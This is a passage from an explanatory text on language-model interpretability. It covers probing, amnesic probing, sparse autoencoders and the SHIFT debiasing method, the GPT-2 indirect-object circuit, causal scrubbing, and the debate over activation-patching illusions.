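is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. If the probe is accurate on new biographies, a simple weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover gender.

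As with the earlier sentiment probe, this doesn't show that the occupation classifier uses gender. The probe reads the language model's activations, which are the same whatever classifier someone trains on them. Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier on the balanced set, and its answers matched gender only 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. A gender probe would be equally accurate in both cases, although the first classifier relies heavily on gender and the second hardly at all. The probe's training data also matters. In the ambiguous set, the gender labels are identical to the occupation labels, so a "gender probe" trained there would just be the occupation classifier.

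A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples instead of detecting information the network already encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every distinct word has a random label. A probe can only succeed at this task by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes for grammatical properties were not selective on ELMo, an early language model. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but much more selective on the second.

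A control task helps separate what the network computed from what the probe learned, but the evidence about the network is still only associational.

### Removing a property and measuring the change

Amnesic probing adds the missing intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property and then delete the direction that the probe uses. If w has length 1, the new activations are

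x′ = x − (w·x)w.

They train another probe on x′, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe can recover the property. Then they run the rest of the network and measure how its behaviour changes. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions, since deleting any direction may do some harm.

In BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing the property affected the model's predictions. A property can therefore be easy to read yet matter little for the task.

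The method has two weaknesses. The first is that it may not remove all the information about gender. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and they have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. If all four combinations are equally common, training a probe like the one described above gives weights of zero. The probe then assigns everyone a 50% chance of being a woman, and there is no direction to delete. But if a later layer multiplies the two activations, it recovers gender exactly, and a null result would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use gender. This matters less when only a linear classifier follows, as in the Bias in Bios experiment, because a linear classifier can't multiply activations either.

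The other weakness is that removing gender may also remove information about occupation. Suppose the directions for gender and occupation have a cosine of 0.6. Deleting the gender direction then also removes 0.6² = 36% of the occupation signal, so occupation accuracy might fall even for a classifier that never used gender. With probes trained on the ambiguous set, the cosine would be 1, and deleting "gender" would delete everything the probe had learned about occupation.

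Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that drawing causal conclusions from deleting a property requires assumptions that researchers rarely state, including that the property was completely removed. None of the ten interpretability papers they chose for close reading had a section on such assumptions. They also cite work by Canby and colleagues that treats completeness and selectivity (leaving other properties intact) as competing goals.

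### Sparse autoencoders

Amnesic probing requires gender labels, and someone has to suspect gender in the first place. Sparse autoencoders may help to find a shortcut that nobody has named. They are meant to replace single neurons, which often mix several concepts, with units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x as

x = b + f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + ε(x).

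Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and the full list of features is the dictionary. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active on this input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training minimises

‖ε(x)‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ(x)|,

averaged over a large collection of text. The second term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given input, and λ sets its strength.

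Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several parts of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and the errors ε(x) made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Training uses no labels, so people must interpret each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Crowdworkers rated these features significantly more interpretable than neurons.

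### SHIFT: letting a person remove the shortcut

Marks and colleagues then used the features to repair the occupation classifier. Their procedure is called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error on its training labels would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person read the passages on which each of these features is most active, and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
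3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still at zero.

The quantity in step 1 is an intervention effect, equal to the error under do(fᵢ = 0) minus the ordinary error. Measuring it separately for every feature would take too many runs of the network, so the researchers approximate it by multiplying the change in the feature by the average slope of the error as the feature goes from its actual value to zero.

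Step 1 left 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The table gives the results on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Matches occupation | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
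| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. The concept bottleneck, an existing method that classifies a text using only its similarity to a list of concepts, removed less of the reliance on gender.

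The comparison with neurons suggests that the features themselves were important. The researchers tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then used the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons whose removal should most reduce the match with gender. Even with this unfair advantage, removing neurons worked much worse than SHIFT did with features.

The retraining result is also some evidence that the gender signal was removed fairly completely. Gender still predicted occupation perfectly in the retraining data, so the classifier could have learned to rely on it again if much of the signal had remained in a usable form. Instead, the match with gender fell from 54.0% to 52.0%.

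Ambiguous data still cannot show which features are relevant, so SHIFT relies on a person who knows that "patients" is relevant to whether someone is a nurse and "she" is not. In this experiment, the researchers made these judgments themselves, knowing which shortcut they had planted. Someone without that knowledge might find the task harder, especially if the shortcut were less obvious than gender. The experiment also covers only one pair of occupations and one very small language model.

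### Automating the judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended the test to the larger model Gemma-2-2B. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

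For the results above, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and removing the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

Sparse autoencoders again made the biased classifiers more accurate. But the language model's ratings were mediocre, and it often rated a related feature as unrelated. Even after the researchers adjusted its instructions, its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

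Another version uses no judge. It trains a probe on the gender labels and removes the features that contribute most to the probe. This is fast and uses few resources, but someone has to identify the shortcut and label it in advance. It therefore tests whether a dictionary keeps gender separate from occupation, but not whether anyone could have discovered that gender was the problem.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied the version without a judge to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. They used four pairs of occupations, such as surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories, where the shortcut was whether a review was positive. For most designs, larger dictionaries scored worse when the number of removed features stayed the same. The researchers suspect that a concept represented by one feature in a small dictionary splits into several in a large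 one, so removing a fixed number leaves part of the concept in place. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was the exception and generally improved with size.

A later audit casts doubt on these rankings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), also a co-author of *SAEBench*, tested the score on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The test included a perfect dictionary, whose 4,096 features were exactly the most common true ones. With ten features removed, this dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, dictionaries closer to the truth tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). On Gemma-2-2B, two of four sparse autoencoders scored worse as training went on, even with only ten features removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score to compare sparse autoencoders.

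The original SHIFT result still holds after the audit, since the occupation classifier did become more accurate on female professors and male nurses. But the audit undermines the inference that a higher score means a better dictionary. For example, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a new training method gives equal or better scores on this test, but those scores are now weak evidence that the method's features are closer to the ones the network uses.

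### Do the features carry over to new data?

If sparse autoencoders isolate meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of their features might avoid shortcuts that an ordinary probe would learn. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mostly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard methods and then from the same set plus sparse-autoencoder probes. With the larger set, they picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly.

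They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered data, such as text translated into another language or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations again generally did better than the sparse-autoencoder probes.

Spurious features were part of the reason. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The eight features most associated with the phrase included one for mentions of living rooms and another that an automatic description linked to materials for scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance, much as in SHIFT. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second task. These modest gains do not fully explain why the probes did worse than logistic regression.

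*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests another reason, which involves new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a female professor for a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a simple boundary between concepts can become a curved one between activations, so a linear probe may fit the combinations in its training data but fail on a new one. Sparse autoencoders also fail, because their single-step encoder does not recover the underlying concepts. In the paper's experiment, an older method called sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, recovered the concepts except for their scale.

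### Are the features the network's own units?

SHIFT treats each feature as a separate part of the network's computation, but many dictionaries can reproduce the same activations. Without the penalty on active features, there would be infinitely many, because one can rotate all the directions and adjust the coefficients to compensate. The penalty rules out most of these, but the dictionary it favours isn't necessarily the one a person would want.

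The biographies provide a small example. Suppose the network represents a person by adding one of two gender directions to one of two occupation directions, all four of length 1 and at right angles. Here are two dictionaries with four features each:

- male, female, professor, nurse
- male professor, female professor, male nurse, female nurse

Both dictionaries reproduce every activation perfectly. The first uses two active features for each person, so the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The second uses only one, and because the sum of two perpendicular unit directions has length √2, the penalty is about 1.41. Training would therefore favour the second dictionary, even though the network built the activations from separate genders and occupations.

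SHIFT wouldn't work with the second dictionary. A person who saw that a feature responds to passages about female nurses would have to either keep it and leave the shortcut in place, or remove it and lose evidence about occupation too. Marks and colleagues did find separate gender features, perhaps because their autoencoders learned from general text. Gender occurs there with so many other properties that a dictionary has no room for a feature for every combination, though a larger dictionary has room for more.

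Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. To study what happens as dictionaries grow, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that reduced the smaller dictionary's error carried information that dictionary had missed, while one that increased the error duplicated something already there.

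Both cases were common. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of the unmatched features was active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the second-smallest, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their features can be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 features of its own and described each feature in the dictionary using about four of them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language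 model only the descriptions of a feature's parts and had it pick the feature's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The decomposition accounts for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The parts also aren't necessarily more fundamental than the whole, because a network might well use a dedicated representation of Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

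Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which training runs with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A later section describes sparse autoencoders that produce readable features from networks with random weights.

Setting the 55 features to zero reduced the classifier's match with gender to 54%, and that remains true even if another dictionary would have divided the activations differently. The claim that the classifier works by combining those particular 67 features is much less secure, because it depends on how the dictionary divides the activations.

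### When the underlying factors can be recovered

Causal representation learning is the study of when data are enough to recover the factors that produced them. It assumes that unknown factors c, such as gender and occupation, generate the observations x through an unknown function g. The aim is to recover c from x, apart from harmless differences in the order and scale of the factors.

This is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Then (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. If the data are generated from c₁ and c₂, a model built on the two mixtures fits the data exactly as well as one built on c₁ and c₂, however many examples there are.

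One solution is to observe how the data change when the factors change. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which some of them helped develop in 2025. These learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, without needing a record of which ones. The autoencoder represents the difference between the two texts' activations, rather than the activations themselves, as a sparse combination of directions. If the changes are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale.

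We can see why this works in the biographies. Let g be the change in activations when only gender changes, and o the change when only occupation changes, again with length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary containing g and o needs one active feature for either kind of pair, with a penalty of 1, while one containing the mixtures (g + o)/√2 and (g − o)/√2 needs two, with a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty now favours the separate concepts, as long as enough of the pairs change only one concept.

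The guarantee covers only the changes that the pairs contain. Joshi and colleagues compare the general problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can't be told apart without a magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together, a sparse shift autoencoder will not separate them. Language models can write pairs in which only gender is meant to change, but these rewrites have the same flaws as the ones used to test reward models. If every pair matched a male professor with a female nurse, the only difference to learn from would be g + o, so the method would return gender and occupation as a single concept.

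## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: testing an explanation by intervention

Removing gender features made the occupation classifier less biased, but it didn't explain how the language model recognised gender. Researchers who want a fuller explanation look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components that they propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary".

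In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 does this. They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. If one word's logit is d higher than another's, that word is e^d times as probable. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

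### Patching as mediation analysis

The COMPAS analyses divided the effect of race into a part that passes through the criminal record and a part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea inside language models, with a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.

Let x be a sentence, x′ an altered version of it, and y a measure of the network's output. Let Z(x) be the activation of some component when the network processes x, and write y(x, Z(x′)) for the output when the network processes x but the component has the value it takes on x′. Averaged over many sentences, the effects are:

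- Total effect: y(x′) − y(x)
- Indirect effect through Z: y(x, Z(x′)) − y(x)
- Direct effect: y(x′, Z(x)) − y(x)

Measuring the indirect effect is activation patching: a researcher runs the network on both sentences and copies the activation across.

Vig and colleagues studied prompts such as "The nurse said that". For this prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measure each effect as the change in this ratio divided by its original value, so the total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. On a related set of sentences, patching ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

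An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a numerical example of an indirect effect. Let y be the logit of the right name minus that of the other name, and let x′ be the same sentence with the first two names swapped: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is still "Mary". The researchers patched four attention heads in the middle layers with their activations from the swapped sentence. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit on average. The indirect effect through these heads is therefore −4.54.

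If both name orders are equally common in the data, the total effect of swapping the names is zero, because swapping only exchanges one half of the sentences for the other. By the same symmetry, the direct effect is also −4.54. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total because the mediator interacts with the rest of the network. The four heads carry information about where the repeated name first appeared, and later heads use that position to look up the other name. If only the position or only the sentence changes, the position points to the wrong name. If both change, the network answers correctly. Someone who looked only at the total effect would conclude that name order doesn't matter to the network.

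In the gender experiments, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is nonlinear. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that treats interpretability research as mediation analysis, notes that researchers often don't say which units make up their proposed mechanisms.

### Twenty-six attention heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Ordinary patching can't separate direct influence from influence through other heads, so they developed path patching. They ran the network on the original sentence but, along the chosen paths, replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They kept all other heads at their original values and measured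 the effect at the end of those paths.

They found 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Find the earlier "John" from the second one, and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Pass on the same information by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the position to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
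| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Together they are supposed to find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains.

The evidence is stronger for some classes of heads than for others. To check that the name movers copy whatever they attend to, the researchers simulated a head attending to a single name. For each name mover, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they list several checks they didn't have time to run. They can't say why the model has negative name movers, but suggest that these heads keep it from being too confident when it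 is wrong.

The algorithm also implies that the network should make more errors when both names appear twice, because it discards repeated names. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part about John's gift. The network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

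This is good evidence that detecting duplicates matters. But the algorithm as stated would discard both names and have to pick one at random, whereas the network still ranked the right one higher 77% of the time. The researchers note that they don't fully understand what happens on these sentences. For instance, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

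### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues knocked out every attention head outside it by replacing the head's activation with an average. They took the average over sentences with three different names, so that it kept the grammar of the template but not the information needed for the task. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full network and C the circuit. They tested the circuit against three criteria.

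**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit scored 3.10 and the full network 3.56, a gap of 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the full network's score. The test kept all the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. Knocking out every feed-forward layer after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the network to perform similarly when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. To see why this is needed, suppose a network contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but if we remove its heads from both the network and the proposed circuit, the network still works while the proposed circuit has no heads left.

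There are too many sets K to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's whole logit difference. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

**Minimality** requires that, for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference was 0.24, and restoring any one of them raised it to between 0.43 and 1.01. Two of the backup heads had much less effect, changing it from 0.41 to 0.45, or by about 1% of the original value.

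The minimality score ignores the direction of the change, so a head can pass by making the circuit worse. One of the three name movers passed this way. With the other two already removed, removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The researchers also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers. Its gap from the full network was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it was clearly less complete, because the network did much better than the circuit when both lost the same heads. Ranking circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation.

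### Restoring and removing

Faithfulness asks whether a set of components is sufficient, while removing a component from an otherwise intact network asks whether it is necessary. Suppose that components A and B both carry the answer in a normal run, and that a corrupted run has lost both:

| How the output depends on A and B | Remove A from the normal run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
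| Either is enough | No change | The answer returns |
| Both are needed | The answer is lost | No change |

A researcher who used only one test would miss A in one of the two rows. Even when patching clearly restores the answer, it doesn't show that the location is unique. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain and patched in activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching any one of the first three feed-forward modules was enough to change the answer to "vacuum cleaner".

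GPT-2's backup heads make removal harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, though they had expected the network to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the negative name movers had become less negative. They suspect that this compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test the idea.

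So a component can have a large role even if removing it has little effect. Suppose the name movers contribute 3 points to the logit difference and the backup heads 0.5, but the backup heads' contribution rises to 3.3 when the name movers are removed. The total then falls only from 3.5 to 3.3. Path patching holds the backup heads at their normal values, so it would give the name movers' direct contribution of 3 points. Both measurements are correct, because the network would do only 0.2 points worse without the name movers even though they contribute 3 points on an ordinary run.

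*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of redundancy as overdetermination, where each of several pathways is enough to produce the same behaviour. It recommends more targeted interventions, since repeating the same ablation on more data would not resolve the overdetermination.

### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

Wang and colleagues' scores show which heads matter, but not whether each head has the function listed in the table. A circuit can be faithful even if the researchers have misunderstood every component in it. *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test. It was published in 2022 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where most of Wang's team also worked.

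In causal scrubbing, the researcher first writes the explanation as a small computational graph and states which part of the network corresponds to each step. The explanation then implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a component is supposed to matter only because it computes some property of the input, the researcher should be able to replace its activation with the one it produces on any other input with the same property. If a component is supposed to be irrelevant, its activation on any input should work. The method makes all the replacements the explanation allows, choosing inputs at random and working back from the output to the input. The better the explanation, the less the network's performance should drop.

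One of Wang and colleagues' experiments resembles a single step of this procedure. It can be read as a test of whether the S-inhibition heads matter only because they carry the position of the repeated name. If so, replacing their activations with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions should leave the logit difference unchanged. The difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so position information accounts for about 69% of the original value. The heads also carry some information about which name to avoid.

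Redwood Research prefers random replacements to zeros or averages because the network may never produce an average activation. An average also lacks the variation of real activations, which can itself affect performance.

The first results showed how demanding the test is. Redwood Research applied it to a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Their full explanation recovered 72% of the network's performance, on a scale where shuffled labels give 0%, although less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%. In a two-layer language model, they also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. The simple version of this account recovered only 35%. A revised version, which let the heads compare three consecutive words instead of one and added several other pathways, recovered 86%.

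Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both the circuit paper and *Causal Scrubbing*, later called their results on the indirect-object task "mediocre". Shlegeris thinks few researchers adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, a judgment Shlegeris considers fair. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test.

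A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, they allow the same replacements, so the test can't distinguish a gender detector from an occupation detector on biographies where all the professors are male and all the nurses are female. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

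### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often want to locate a property more precisely than a whole component, for example in one direction among a layer's activations. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let a and a′ be a component's activations on sentences x and x′. Patching along v gives

a + (v·a′ − v·a)v,

which changes the activation along v and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was.

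It seems natural to conclude that if this changes the output as expected, the network uses v to represent the property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this doesn't follow. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x
- y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value on all real inputs.

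When the current input is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). We patch in values from an input of 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching h₁ has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and neither does patching h₂, because it is 0 in both cases. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two units that had no effect on their own, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

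The patch works because the disconnected unit determines how far the patch moves the activations, and that movement also activates the dormant unit. The result looks exactly like a successful patch of h₃, although neither unit plays any part in the normal computation.

The same thing can happen in GPT-2. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so the feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between them. Wang and colleagues found that this part contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find the direction in these hidden activations that most changes the answer when patched from a sentence with the names swapped. They did the same for the residual stream,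 the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

The table shows how much each patch reduces the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher average logit.

| What they patched | Reduction, feed-forward layer | Answers flipped | Reduction, residual stream | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
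| The direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the feed-forward layer, patching a single direction seems to have a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part. In the residual stream, the three main patches have roughly similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so "connected" means that the three name movers read it.) The residual direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual direction is faithful to the network's computation and that the feed-forward one is an illusion.

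They expect such directions to be common. If one component sends information to another through the residual stream, the feed-forward layers in between also receive that information, so their activations will vary with it. Those layers can also write to the residual stream in the relevant direction, whether or not they normally do. A direction that combines these two properties changes the answer.

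### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed the optimisation method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as real features of how networks represent information. Activations vary along whatever directions the inputs produce, and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid the disconnected dimensions.

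They also argue that even the genuine direction h₃ in the toy network would fail the test of removing the disconnected part. The part of h₃ connected to the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so 80% of the effect is gone.

This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching along the line that the connected part spans, which requires rescaling that part to length 1. The output is then 5, so h₃ passes, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the misleading direction passes too, because the toy network has only one connected direction and every patch reduces to it. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction in this example. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose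 feed-forward layer has hundreds of connected directions.

They also object to the measurements. The patch in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the reduction in the logit difference can mislead, because a fall in a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 starts from odds of about 33 to 1 in these experiments, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference lowers them to about 6 to 1. As Makelov and colleagues argue, three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

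Counting flipped answers has the opposite weakness, because it misses contributions too small to change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues found that patching along a direction in any single head of layer 8 flipped no answers, and that patching the layer's two S-inhibition heads together flipped fewer than 20%. They conclude that the position information is spread over many heads. Omitting the two S-inhibition heads still did the most damage, in line with the original circuit.

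Makelov and colleagues concede that the feed-forward layer might instead contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, in which case the patch would reveal one of them. Even in the toy network, rotating the hidden units turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. They can call the result an illusion only if they treat components such as heads and feed-forward layers as meaningful units.

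Their best argument against the cancelling explanation is that they still found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. If such a direction exists regardless of what the layer has learned, finding one is not evidence that the layer learned to represent name positions. Patching the direction still changes the answer, however. This disagreement is about two of the assumptions that Lin and Liu say users of activation patching should state: that a patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the chosen measure reflects the property of interest.

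The same geometry may explain an earlier finding that ROME, a method for editing facts, succeeds even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. ROME changes one layer's weights so that a model gives a new answer, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues show that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction, and that the effect nearly disappears without the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

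Wu and colleagues criticise a related experiment for fitting a separate direction to each pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair has to reproduce only one answer, so it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiments, in which Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects, places and templates.

### New prompts and different settings

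A circuit that passes these tests on one set of prompts may still fail on others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 research as evidence that circuits often fail to generalise and that minor experimental choices can change which circuit a method finds. Joshi and colleagues likewise describe circuits that are brittle on different prompts, even though ablating them suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance on changed data as a limitation of mechanistic interpretability in general.

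In the indirect-object study, the choice of replacement activation could affect whether a head looked important. Every sentence in the task repeats one name. If researchers replaced a duplicate-token head's activation with its average over these sentences, the average would still carry the information that a name is repeated, so the head could look unimportant even if the network relied on it. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names. They also found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results.

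The number of heads also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Wang and colleagues included a backup head if its effect was above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, though they report that the exact selection made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 study of published circuits, found two that could lose 20% of their connections and still match the full model almost as well.

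The choice of measure also limits what a circuit explains. The logit difference compares only the two names, and GPT-2 small almost always favors the correct one. But the model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so much of the probability goes to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, probably because it defines success more strictly. The circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it produces a name at all.

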